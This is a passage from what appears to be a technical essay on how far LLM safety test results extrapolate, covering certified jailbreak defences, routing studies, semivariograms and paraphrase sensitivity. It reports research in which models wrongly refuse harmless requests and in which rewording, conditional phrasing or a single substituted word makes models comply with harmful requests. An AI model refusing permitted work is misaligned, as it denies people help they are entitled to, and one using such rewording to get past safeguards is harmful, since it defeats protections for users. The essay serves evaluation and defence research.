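Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report certified radii several times larger than those of Chen and colleagues. Their system hides a random selection of the user's tokens and takes a vote between refusing and complying. They assume the attacker can't change the fixed text around the user's message, such as the system prompt, and can edit only a limited number of tokens in the message. They also trained Llama 3 8B on prompts with hidden tokens so that it could handle missing tokens.

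The reported radii don't follow from the proof. Let ρ be the chance that a copy hides every edited token. Under the theorem, the edits can't change the verdict if the winning side's lead, as a share of the votes, is more than 1 − 2ρ. But the proof gives a threshold of 2 − 2ρ, which is much harder to meet.

A simple case shows that the theorem is wrong as stated. Suppose the system keeps 70 per cent of the tokens in each copy of a request, and the model refuses every copy unless it contains one particular token. An attacker who adds that token to the request changes 70 per cent of the votes, so the system complies. Since ρ is 0.3, the theorem requires a lead of only 0.4 and wrongly certifies the original, unanimous refusal. The condition in the proof requires a lead of 1.4, which is impossible, so it correctly gives no certificate.

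The next table compares the median radii Cheng and colleagues report with the maximum their proof allows. It also gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

| Tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Reported radius | Most the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 40% | 62.4% | 18 | 1 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |

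The corrected radii agree with the worked example, where a certificate that hides 90 per cent of the tokens could cover at most six changed tokens. At that setting, the model scored 34.2 per cent on an exam where random guessing would get about 25 per cent.

The defence may still work well against known attacks. Cheng and colleagues report that keeping 70 per cent of the tokens reduced the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent. This result doesn't establish anything about edits that nobody tried.

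### What lies inside the radius

A certificate shows that the verdict stays the same, which is useful only if the *correct* verdict stays the same too. A system that provably refuses everything within five word changes of a question about killing a person will also refuse the same question about killing a computer process. Better training can't remove this conflict, because wherever a harmless request is one edit away from a dangerous one, a system that treats both correctly must have a certified radius of zero at each.

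The guarantee also applies only to the voting system. The model inside it may comply with a request that differs by one token from a request the system is certified to refuse, so a developer who certifies the vote and then deploys the model alone has no guarantee. A developer who keeps the vote has to run it on every prompt. Voting on an answer takes far fewer copies than certifying it, and Cohen and colleagues could label an image in 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. But a language model that writes a long answer to each of 100 copies needs about 100 times as much computation as one that answers once.

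Most certificates cover a yes-or-no verdict because they rely on a vote, which requires answers that can match. Two altered copies of a prompt will rarely produce the same paragraph, so there is no majority paragraph to return. Chen and colleagues describe using a judge to label each full response as safe or unsafe, so that the proof covers the share of safe responses. They say this may remain difficult in practice, and their own certificates are for detectors. A detector's certificate shows that the system will keep flagging a request, but it doesn't cover the quality or accuracy of answers to requests that the detector lets through.

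Each prompt also needs its own certificate. In the worked example, a request that the model refused in only 60 per cent of copies would have a radius of zero, even though the majority verdict was refusal. A certificate with a radius of five tokens covers an enormous number of strings, but only a tiny share of all possible prompts. A developer could compute a certificate for each new prompt as it arrives. That would show that neighbouring prompts get the same verdict, but if none of those neighbours has been tested, it wouldn't show that the verdict is right.

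Paraphrases are the prompt edits that matter most to ordinary users, but they are usually too many word edits away for a certificate to cover. "How do I build a bomb?" and "What are the steps for making an explosive device?" have no words in common, so it takes nine word edits to turn one into the other. With a 95 per cent vote, certifying nine edits would require deleting about 94 per cent of the words, which would leave two thirds of the copies of the first question blank. The system would treat the two questions alike mainly because it had deleted nearly all of both, and it would have almost as much trouble distinguishing either from "How do I build a boat?"

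## Whether similar prompts get similar results on average

Nobody has proved that an ordinary language model treats similar prompts alike over a useful distance, but models may still do so most of the time. Evaluators can look for this weaker property in test results. Much of the evidence comes from *routing*, choosing which of several language models should answer each query so that easy queries can go to cheap models. A router has to predict how well each model would do before any of them has answered, as an evaluator does for an untested prompt.

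### Predicting a score from tested neighbours

The simplest kind of router uses *nearest neighbours*. It computes a sentence embedding of the new query, finds the k tested queries with the closest embeddings, and averages each model's scores on them. If a model answered 80 of the 100 nearest queries correctly, the router predicts a score of 0.8 on the new one.

In *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, Li (2025) used results from public leaderboards to compare nearest neighbours with trained predictors, from linear regression to several kinds of neural network. Each router chose models at many trade-offs between quality and cost, and Li rated the resulting curve out of 100. Nearest neighbours averaged 52.68 with k = 100, a small neural network 51.71 and linear regression 53.14. Choosing models at random scored 40.35, and a perfect router, given every result in advance, scored 64.91.

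Predictions from the nearest neighbours were therefore about as good as those from the trained methods, but some of the neighbours were not very near. On one benchmark, AlpacaEval, the router had only 563 tested queries to search, so the nearest 100 were 18 per cent of them. Using only the nearest 10 lowered the average score to 49.23, probably in part because an average of 10 results is noisier than an average of 100. Even so, a prediction from 100 neighbours may be closer to an average for the topic than to the result on one similar prompt.

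*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger comparison of 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Choosing models by nearest neighbours gave correct answers 76.95 per cent of the time on average, against 77.01 per cent for the best method. But the best router on each benchmark was 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below a perfect one. Chance variation between runs explains little of this gap. When the researchers collected ten responses per query on one benchmark and took the majority result, the perfect router's accuracy fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 per cent.

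Lu and colleagues argue that routers mostly learn which models are good overall. On hard queries, which few models answered correctly, the correct answers were spread more evenly across the models, but the routers still chose the strongest models about as often as they did on all queries. On one benchmark, the best single model scored 11.4 points below the perfect router. Every router fell at least 10.6 points short of perfect on every benchmark, so routing on that benchmark gained at most 0.8 points over sending every query to the best single model. The gain seems to have been larger, about 7 points, on a benchmark with 112 models.

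The success of nearest neighbours is weaker evidence for smoothness than it appears, because on some benchmarks a predictor that used only each model's average score, and not the query, would choose models almost as well. An evaluator usually has one model and wants to know how its failures vary from prompt to prompt, so knowing which model is strongest doesn't help.

### Correlations over bins can hide weak links between prompts

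Li also measured the effect of distance more directly by correlating, for each pair of queries, the models' scores on one query with their scores on the other. This measure of agreement is high when the same models do well on both. When Li binned the pairs by embedding distance, agreement fell as distance grew. The correlation between distance and agreement was −0.815 for a set of science questions and −0.875 for a set of school mathematics problems.

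These correlations appear to be calculated over the bins, so each data point is an average of many pairs. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual pairs and can make a weak relationship look strong. If distance explained 1 per cent of the variation in agreement across individual pairs, the correlation would be −0.1 over pairs but about −0.82 over bins of 200 independent pairs each.

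Li's reported figures are good evidence that results agree less, on average, as prompts get further apart. But Li gives neither the number of bins nor the correlation over individual pairs, so the relationship between distance and agreement for individual pairs could be strong or very weak. Without the correlation over pairs, we can't tell how well a pass on one prompt predicts a pass on a similar, untested prompt.

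The measure of agreement also ignores the overall level of the scores. If three models have failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on one query and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on another, agreement is perfect. But the first model meets a tolerance of 0.1 on the first query and fails four times as often on the second.

To explain why nearest neighbours work, Li proves a theorem that assumes *locality*, which means that whenever two queries are within a distance δ, a model's scores on them differ by less than ε(δ), which shrinks to zero as δ does. Like the Lipschitz condition, locality must hold for every pair of queries, so a falling average can't establish it. The proof also assumes that no region of the space is extremely rare among the queries. This is reasonable for a router that aims to do well on average, but a safety evaluator may care most about prompts that hardly anyone sends.

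### How many dimensions the queries fill

In Li's theorem, the number of queries that must be tested grows exponentially with the *intrinsic dimension* of the embeddings, as in the covering argument. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary, and it can be far smaller than the number of coordinates in each embedding.

Li estimated the embeddings' intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, which compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second-nearest is typically about 41 per cent further away than the nearest in two dimensions, but only about 2.5 per cent further in 28, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface. The estimates for RouterBench, a collection of six sets of queries, ranged from about 2 to 28, although each embedding had 768 coordinates. For queries that combined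 text and images, they ranged from 13 to 18.

The difference between 2 and 28 dimensions matters a lot to an evaluator who hopes to improve predictions by running more tests. Testing thirteen times as many queries would cut the distance to the nearest one by a factor of about 3.6 in 2 dimensions, but by only about 9 per cent in 28. Lu and colleagues made an increase of this size, from 23,027 queries to 302,371, and also used a larger embedding model, but nearest-neighbour accuracy rose by only 0.49 points.

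A high dimension could explain why the extra data helped so little, but so could embeddings that leave out much of what determines whether a model succeeds. A dimension estimate can't rule out the second explanation because it describes only the embeddings. For example, the estimated dimension could be low even if the embeddings miss negations.

### Measuring how quickly scores diverge

A *semivariogram* shows how much scores differ at each distance. It comes from geostatistics, where researchers use it to study how measurements vary across a piece of land. An evaluator can compute one from existing test results:

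1. Score and embed every prompt, then calculate the distance between every two prompts.
2. Sort the pairs by distance and divide them into bins of equal size.
3. In each bin, square the difference in score for every pair, take the mean, and halve it.
4. Fit a smooth curve through the bins, then repeat the calculation on random resamples of the prompts to see how uncertain it is.

Halving makes the curve level off at the variance of the scores once prompts are far enough apart to be unrelated. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the curve's height is half the share of pairs whose verdicts differ. If a model fails 10 per cent of prompts, two unrelated prompts get different verdicts 18 per cent of the time, so the curve levels off at 0.09. If very similar prompts get different verdicts only 8 per cent of the time, the curve starts at about 0.04.

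Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used this method to study system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's messages. Their software repeatedly rewrites a system prompt to improve a model's accuracy on a task. They fitted the curve

γ(d) = c₀ + c₁ × (1 − e^(−d/a)),

where d is the cosine distance between two system prompts. The *nugget*, c₀, is the height at distance zero. It includes noise from repeated runs and any real differences between prompts closer together than the data can resolve. The *range*, a, describes how quickly the curve rises from there to its final level.

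The three tasks were writing financial formulas as code (Formula), labelling items in financial text (FiNER) and doing jobs in simulated apps (AppWorld). The last column, calculated here from the fitted values, gives the root mean square difference in accuracy. The true figure is higher if the nugget is above zero.

| Task | System prompts | Range | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 | Typical difference in accuracy at distance 0.1 |
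|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 | at least 5.5 points |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 | at least 6.6 points |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 | at least 2.3 points |

At a distance of 0.3, one system prompt's accuracy still predicts another's fairly well on FiNER, but poorly on the other two tasks. An evaluator who measured the range on one task and assumed it held for another could be wrong by a factor of almost four.

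Zhu and colleagues describe the range as the distance at which accuracy becomes effectively uncorrelated, but their formula still gives a correlation of e^(−1), or 0.37, at that distance. The correlation falls to 0.05 at about three times the range, which is a cosine distance of about 0.5 for Formula and AppWorld and about 2, the largest possible, for FiNER.

The study is a good model of the procedure, but it doesn't show that a model behaves similarly on similar user requests. It compares system prompts written for one task, and each score is an average over 90 to 1,000 examples. Two system prompts could have the same accuracy but fail on different examples. The researchers also included only prompts that had ranked among the best two at some stage of the search. If a small edit ruined a good prompt's accuracy, the edited prompt would usually have been left out, so the curves probably make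 accuracy look smoother across system prompts than it is.

### Flat regions and sharp boundaries inside the network

Experiments on the internal vectors of language models suggest how behaviour can be smooth on average and still change abruptly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts and recorded the model's internal vector for each prompt's last token after the first layer. They then moved from one vector to the other in 50 steps, ran the rest of the model from each point, and measured how much the output had changed.

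For prompts with different meanings, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The researchers concluded that the space contains *stable regions*, within which the output changes little, separated by sharp boundaries. For similar prompts, the output changed at a steady rate, which they took as a sign that both vectors were in the same region. But the plots show only each output's share of the total change, so a steady rate doesn't mean the total was small.

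The jumps were steeper in larger models and later in training, and untrained models showed almost none. The Gemma family was an exception to this pattern, and the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. The experiments covered models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found similar structure in newer Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They traced circles through the space of internal vectors and measured how quickly the output of later layers changed along each circle. Vectors from real text were in separate basins, where the output changed slowly, and between the basins were barriers, where it changed quickly. Artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance generally shared one basin. The barrier between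 two real vectors was higher than the barrier between two artificial ones 93.8 to 99.6 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, vectors from refusals fell into one basin and vectors from compliant responses into another. Moving the vector at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the layers correct small disturbances by pulling vectors back towards the basins, which could explain why many small changes to a prompt have no visible effect.

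*How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2023) reports that a trained image classifier stretched its input space most near the boundaries between classes.

A test result should extrapolate well within a flat region, and most small changes to a prompt may stay inside one. But the steepest boundary determines the Lipschitz constant. If training makes the regions flatter and the boundaries sharper, a model can become smoother on average while its Lipschitz constant grows.

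The evaluator also doesn't know where the boundaries are. Most points on the line between two internal vectors don't correspond to any prompt, and a single word can move a prompt into another region. For example, Janiak and colleagues classed "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in" as dissimilar. Which prompts are close together inside the network also depends on the model. According to *From Directions to Regions* (2026), the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B cluster mainly by type of token, while those of Llama 3.1 8B cluster more by meaning.

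### Rare failures barely change the averages

Suppose a model always fails on 1 prompt in 10,000, and these prompts are scattered so that their neighbours all pass. In a pair of prompts at any distance, the chance that exactly one fails is about 2 × 0.0001, or 0.0002. The squared difference in score is then 1, so the failures add

½ × 0.0002 × 1 = 0.0001

to the semivariogram at every distance. This raises the whole curve slightly without changing its shape. If the curve levelled off at 0.09 before, it now levels off at 0.0901. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring prompts would fall to 0.4994.

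Even a perfectly measured semivariogram couldn't identify these failures. A second model with a failure probability of 0.0001 on every prompt would be as smooth as possible, with a Lipschitz constant of 0. But if the evaluator runs each prompt once, both models produce failures at random on 1 prompt in 10,000, so their semivariograms are the same. The evaluator can tell them apart by running each prompt repeatedly, but only if the sample includes a prompt on which the first model always fails. A random sample of 5,000 prompts would miss all such prompts 61 per cent of the time.

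Failures this rare still matter when a service is large. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 rate of use, there would be 250,000 of them a day. A nearest-neighbour method wouldn't predict them either. If one of the 100 nearest prompts had failed, it would give the new prompt a failure probability of 0.01, whether the true value was 0 or 1.

Real failures are not always so isolated, as Broadwater and Broadwater's repeated runs showed. Testing around known failures can uncover others in the same cluster, but it does little to find isolated ones.

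### Estimating averages and choosing the next test

Average smoothness helps an evaluator estimate a model's mean score on prompts that differ somewhat from the test set. The evaluator can predict the score on each new prompt from the scores on similar tested prompts, then average the predictions. If individual predictions are typically off by 0.3, but the errors are independent and average zero, the estimated mean over 10,000 prompts will typically be off by about 0.003.

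Shared errors don't cancel, so the evaluator should test a random sample of the new prompts to check the estimate. This matters most when the topic changes. Li built routers from one set of queries and tested them on others. The nearest-neighbour router's score fell from 76.54 to 73.91, the smallest drop of any method. This is mildly encouraging, but a model that is strong overall is often strong on a new topic too, so a router can do well there even if it predicts results on individual queries poorly.

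A semivariogram can also help an evaluator avoid redundant tests. On the fitted curve for FiNER, the scores of two prompts at a distance of 0.1 have a correlation of 0.86, so testing both is equivalent to only about 1.08 independent tests for estimating a mean. For Formula at a distance of 0.3, the correlation is 0.18, and testing both is equivalent to about 1.7 independent tests. Spreading tests out therefore gives a better estimate from the same number of tests, provided the evaluator weights the results by how often people send each kind of prompt.

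Li suggests two signs that a prediction may be unreliable: the nearest tested queries are unusually far away, or their results differ. Either is a sensible reason to test a prompt next. Distant neighbours suggest a gap in the test set, while different results from close neighbours may mean that a boundary runs between them. Repeating the runs on those neighbours first is a quick way to check whether the difference is just noise.

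## How much behaviour changes when a request is reworded

People who want the same thing from a model usually word their requests differently, so an evaluator who has tested one wording needs to know whether the result holds for others. *Paraphrase sensitivity* is the change in a model's behaviour when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, and it determines the allowance c for wording in the Lipschitz condition. Evaluators can measure it directly, whereas certificates rarely cover paraphrases and a semivariogram mixes rewordings of one request with different requests.

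### Running the test

A rewording test has six steps:

1. Choose a request and a requirement, and write paraphrases before seeing any of the tested model's responses.
2. Have people or independent judges compare each paraphrase with the original, and discard those that change the meaning.
3. Run every wording several times at the same settings, including the original.
4. Score all the responses with one judge, whose instructions stay the same throughout.
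5. Separate the variation between wordings from the variation between runs.
6. Read the failures, and check again that those wordings kept the meaning.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) is a good example of the second step. A language model rewrote 285 questions about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. Two other models then judged whether each rewrite had the same meaning, kept the same constraints, read naturally and really changed the wording. The researchers dropped a rewrite if either judge rejected it on any point, which left 262. They didn't repair rejected rewrites or let the tested models' answers affect the selection.

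Rewordings need this check even when they are written carefully. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) used five wordings of each kind of objection that a user might raise to a model's answer, and measured how often the model then abandoned its answer. The measured rate was 0.9 per cent for one wording and 25 to 30 per cent for three others. But those three had lost an explicit request to reconsider, and many of the responses counted as abandonment only disputed the objection. For instance, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends. Such replies made up 50 to 99 per cent of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model.

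According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), different wordings with the same meaning measure the same thing only if the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring also stay fixed.

### Forty wordings and a 5 per cent failure rate

Suppose an evaluator tests 40 wordings of one request, and 5 per cent of the responses fail. Every wording might fail 5 per cent of the time, or two wordings might always fail while the other 38 never do.

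One run of each wording can't show whether every wording fails 5 per cent of the time or two wordings always fail and the rest never do. The second case always gives exactly two failures, but the first also does so 28 per cent of the time. A second run usually shows which is true. In the second case the same two wordings will fail again, while in the first the chance that two or more wordings fail both times is about 0.5 per cent.

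The table shows what to expect from ten runs of each wording.

| | Every wording fails 5% of the time | Two wordings always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 400 runs | about 20 | 20 |
| Wordings with at least one failure | about 16 | 2 |
| Variance between wordings | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Variance between runs | 0.0475 | 0 |

The last two rows come from a standard formula. If p is the failure probability of a randomly chosen wording, the variance of a single verdict is

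Var(p) + the average of p(1 − p).

The first term is the variance between wordings, and the second is the variance between runs of the same wording. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses this formula to separate differences between questions from differences between runs. When a test covers many requests, the formula needs a third term for the difficulty of each request, as in *Brittlebench* (2026).

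Estimating each p from a limited number of runs adds noise. With ten runs per wording, the measured failure rates in the first case would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, even though all 40 wordings are equally safe. To correct for this noise, the evaluator can calculate r(1 − r)/(n − 1) for each wording, where r is its measured failure rate and n is its number of runs, and subtract the average of these values from the variance of the measured rates.

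The error from running each prompt only once depends on what the evaluator measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt explained 36 per cent of the variance in the originality of responses, and differences between repeated runs explained 11 per cent. For fluency, the choice of prompt explained 4 per cent and differences between repeated runs explained 34 per cent. Someone who compared the fluency of responses to two prompts using one run of each would therefore mostly be measuring chance.

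The two cases have very different implications for extrapolation. If the evaluator tolerates a failure probability of 0.1, every wording passes in the first case, and c can be 0. In the second case, two wordings have a failure probability of 1, so c has to be 1 and a pass on one wording guarantees nothing about another. Users who pick a wording at random see an average failure rate of 5 per cent in both cases. Someone trying to get a failure also has a similar chance in ten attempts. Ten runs of a single wording produce at least one failure 40 per cent of the time in the first case, and ten different wordings do so 44 per cent of the time in the second.

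The fewer wordings a test tries, the more common bad wordings can be without the test finding one. For tests that randomly sample the allowed changes to an input, *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula that applies to clean runs of a single prompt. If forty sampled wordings all come back clean, we can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 7 per cent of wordings always fail. With five clean wordings, that limit rises to about 45 per cent.

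These figures apply only to wordings from the same source as those tested. If one language model wrote all the paraphrases, the figures describe the average over that model's paraphrases, and users may phrase requests in ways it never would.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Early research on this problem was about formatting. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that accuracy on prompts containing a few solved examples varied widely with details such as whitespace, separators and layout. Heverin (2026) recounts in *Prompt Injection Evaluations* that the best format for one model often did not suit another. In the same period, changing the labels on multiple-choice options from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models.

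Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to ignore what the model writes and compare the probabilities it gives to the options. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the full answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also report a remaining range of 17 points. That must be a mistake, since 12 values with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.)

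This is strong evidence that the early results exaggerated changes in average accuracy, but much weaker evidence about individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark in all 12 templates. On 27 per cent of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. The share was 14 per cent for the science questions, where Gemma's average had hardly moved because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, and 48 per cent for a much harder set. Hua and colleagues find it reassuring that the other 73 per cent never changed, but the 27 per cent that did should worry an evaluator who wants to extrapolate from a single prompt.

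Later work shows the same contrast between stable averages and changing individual answers. *SecJev* (2026) tested small security-decision models on 1,400 questions and a paraphrase of each. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by less than 1 point at every model size, but it changed 1.6 to 4.6 per cent of individual answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested an added instruction meant to make models safer on clinical questions. The original instruction lowered the rate of unsafe responses by 29.4 points, and two rewordings lowered it by 29.4 and 28.1 points. Yet when the researchers repeated the test five times at a temperature of 0.8, only 68 per cent of individual verdicts were the same every time.

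The effect of rewording also depends on the answer format. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) restricted seven models to single-token answers and found that altered prompts changed their performance. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Evaluations of chat models should therefore let them answer as they would in use.

A language model used as the judge is also sensitive to wording, so it can add systematic error as well as random noise. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 sets of instructions for the same judge. The measured rate of harmful responses from one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. Some of the instructions also differed in structure, but surface rewording alone moved the rate by an average of 10.8 percentage points across six models. Rewording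 the judge's instructions partway through a test can therefore make an unchanged model appear to change.

### Paraphrases and refusals

Refusals are harder to study than exam answers because people don't always agree on when a model should refuse. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) avoided some of this difficulty in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* by using harmless requests that look risky. They built ParaGuard, a dataset of about 10,000 prompts, by grouping each of 2,000 original requests with five paraphrases. They then ran nine models on the prompts at temperature 0 and identified refusals by searching the responses for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't".

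Refusal rates ranged from 1.9 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2 per cent for Llama 2 13B. But a refusal rate doesn't show how often paraphrases of the same request get different verdicts. Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts. A full cluster contains six wordings of one request, so the model could have refused every wording of about 84 requests, or one wording each of 499.

Anonto and colleagues gave each refused prompt a "confusion" score. To calculate it, they compared how the model processed that prompt and the five most similar prompts it accepted, using token vectors, token probabilities and how predictable each text was to the model. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B had almost the same refusal rate, but 41 per cent of Mistral's refusals had a high score, compared with 0.4 per cent of Qwen's.

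It isn't clear that this makes Qwen more consistent. The score rises when the model represents the refused and accepted prompts less similarly, which arguably makes the different verdicts less contradictory. The accepted neighbours also don't have to come from the same cluster. The check for similar meaning was loose, requiring a cosine similarity of only 0.60, when a negated sentence can easily score above 0.9. Counting the clusters that contained both refused and accepted prompts would have been simpler and more informative.

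In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model responded safely to some wordings of a request and unsafely to others. They wrote 115 ambiguous requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and gave 20 models five wordings of each. On average, models responded safely to all five wordings for 53 per cent of the requests, unsafely to all five for 21 per cent, and safely to only some for 25 per cent.

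A quarter is a lot, but the paper describes only one response to each wording, so some of the mixed sets may reflect chance. If a model failed with probability 0.05 on every wording of a request, running it once on each of five wordings would give mixed verdicts 23 per cent of the time. This can't explain the whole pattern, because such a model would almost never fail on all five wordings. But without repeated runs, we can't tell how many of the sets are mixed because of the wording. Uppaal and colleagues also chose requests near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a small change in the model's probabilities is most likely to change the verdict.

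Heverin's experiment shows that failures can cluster by request. Heverin took about 65 harmful requests that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused, and made 25 variations of each. GPT-4.1 failed on 5.3 per cent of the variations and GPT-4o on 4.4 per cent. If every variation had been equally likely to fail, about 74 per cent of the requests to GPT-4.1 and 67 per cent of those to GPT-4o would have had at least one failure. The actual figures were 32 and 28 per cent, and those requests averaged about four failures each.

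The type of content requested predicted failure better than the type of variation did. GPT-4.1 failed on 24 per cent of requests for ransomware-related text and GPT-4o on 16 per cent, but neither failed on any request for malware code. Evaluators can therefore run more tests on the kinds of request where models have already failed. However, some variations asked for less detail or added safety limits, so they changed the request as well as its wording. A partly helpful answer to one of these might have been appropriate.

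### Sentence form

Some changes of wording have much larger effects than others. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 100 harmful requests, originally phrased as commands, in seven other grammatical forms, including questions, passives and conditionals. They ran each version ten times on each of 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and counted an attack as successful if at least one of the ten responses was harmful.

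The conditional form had the highest attack success rate for every model. The increase over commands ranged from 15 points for Tulu 3 70B to 71 points for Apertus 8B.

These increases are in the chance of at least one failure in ten tries, which can rise much more than the failure probability of a single response. If the failure probability rises from 0.02 to 0.2 on every request, the chance of at least one failure in ten rises from 18 to 89 per cent, which is also an increase of 71 points. Klerings and colleagues measured both for a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. The worst form raised success over ten tries by 60 points. When the model gave one response at temperature 0, the increase was only 24 points, but that is still far more than most evaluators would tolerate.

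The training data seems to be part of the cause. In three open datasets for the last stages of training, between 59 and 87 per cent of the classified prompts ended in a command. To test this explanation, Klerings and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety examples that were all commands. No attacks written as commands succeeded against this model, but 85 per cent of those in the conditional form did. When the model was instead trained on safety examples in varied forms, the success rate for the conditional form fell to 8 per cent. The rate for commands rose to 23 per cent, possibly because this model had seen fewer safety examples written as commands.

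The model trained only on commands shows how badly test results can extrapolate. An evaluator could run 100 commands ten times each, see no failures, and then find that 85 of the same requests fail in another grammatical form. Testing more commands wouldn't have revealed the problem. The evaluator needs to vary the grammatical form deliberately, because a paraphrasing program may keep the form of the original.

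*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) found a similar effect in Qwen3.5-VL-27B, a model that also accepts images. It refused 29.6 per cent of 108 statements outright, but only 8.3 per cent when the researchers turned them into questions. That drop could be reasonable, because a question doesn't mean the same as a statement. But when the researchers added an affirmation that restored the original meaning, the refusal rate rose only to 19.4 per cent.

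### Single words

Adding a single word to a request can change whether a model refuses it. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, running each prompt ten times. They added one alarming word, unrelated to the request, to the end of 130 harmful prompts that all the models had answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

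They then took harmless requests that a model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points. As a control, they replaced a word that their method rated as unimportant. That changed refusals by at most 2 points, so neither random variation nor editing in general explains the result.

Substituting one word lowered the rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests by 28 points, so the Lipschitz constant for that rate is at least 0.28 per word in that model. A test passed with a margin of 0.1 would therefore not cover even one substituted word. The same kind of substitution also lowered refusals of harmful requests by 8 to 23 points.

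Zhang and colleagues used the models' internal vectors to find the most sensitive word in each prompt, so most synonym swaps will do much less. They also relied on language models to check that the meaning stayed the same. Their results suggest that people are bad at guessing which words matter. They tried 24 words of six types that they expected to reassure a model, such as words suggesting a professional or educational purpose, and none of the types significantly lowered refusals. Ten words found by their method lowered refusals of harmful requests by 19 points. The ranking of words also differed between models, so a list of sensitive words for one model would be only a rough guide to another.

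### Most apparent failures disappear on inspection

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) show in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* how much the last step of the procedure matters. They collected the safety claims in the system cards (documents in which developers describe a model's expected behaviour) for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and matched them to 97 harmful requests. A program then made 1,836 variations of the requests by swapping synonyms, adding or deleting modifiers, paraphrasing, and changing the person or social group mentioned.

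Both models refused more than 95 per cent of the original requests. Three automatic judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with a variation. People who read these cases confirmed only 19 of them.

Half of the 312 variations had lost the harmful intent, so helping with them was not a failure. In most of the rest, the response didn't really comply. The program had required a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 for most types of variation, which evidently wasn't enough to preserve intent.

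In a random sample of the variations, 89 per cent had kept the harmful intent, but among those flagged as failures only 28 per cent had. A variation that accidentally becomes harmless usually gets a helpful answer, which the judges then flag as a failure. An evaluator therefore has to check the flagged variations, because a random sample would not show how many of them had lost the harmful intent.

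The two models gave a combined total of about 3,400 responses to variations of requests they had refused. The judges flagged about 9 per cent of these responses as failures, and human readers confirmed 19, or about 0.6 per cent of all the responses. The true rate could be higher, because nobody read the responses that the judges had labelled as refusals, and the readers couldn't settle some of the flagged cases. But 3 of the 19 confirmed failures came from changing the social group in the request, which goes beyond rewording.

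The 19 failures were somewhat clustered, coming from 11 of the 167 combinations of model and request. Moshood and colleagues also ran every flagged variation four more times. The judges labelled about 80 per cent of the new responses as compliance, which suggests that many of the verdicts depended on the prompt and not on chance. The paper doesn't give this figure separately for the 19 confirmed failures, but it reports that the model complied in all five runs for one of them, much like the two wordings that always fail in the worked example.

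A failure rate of 0.6 per cent is low, but the confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine claims that the researchers could test this way. A developer who writes that a model "refuses" a kind of request is making a worst-case claim, so a single wording that the model complies with refutes it.

### Are newer models steadier?

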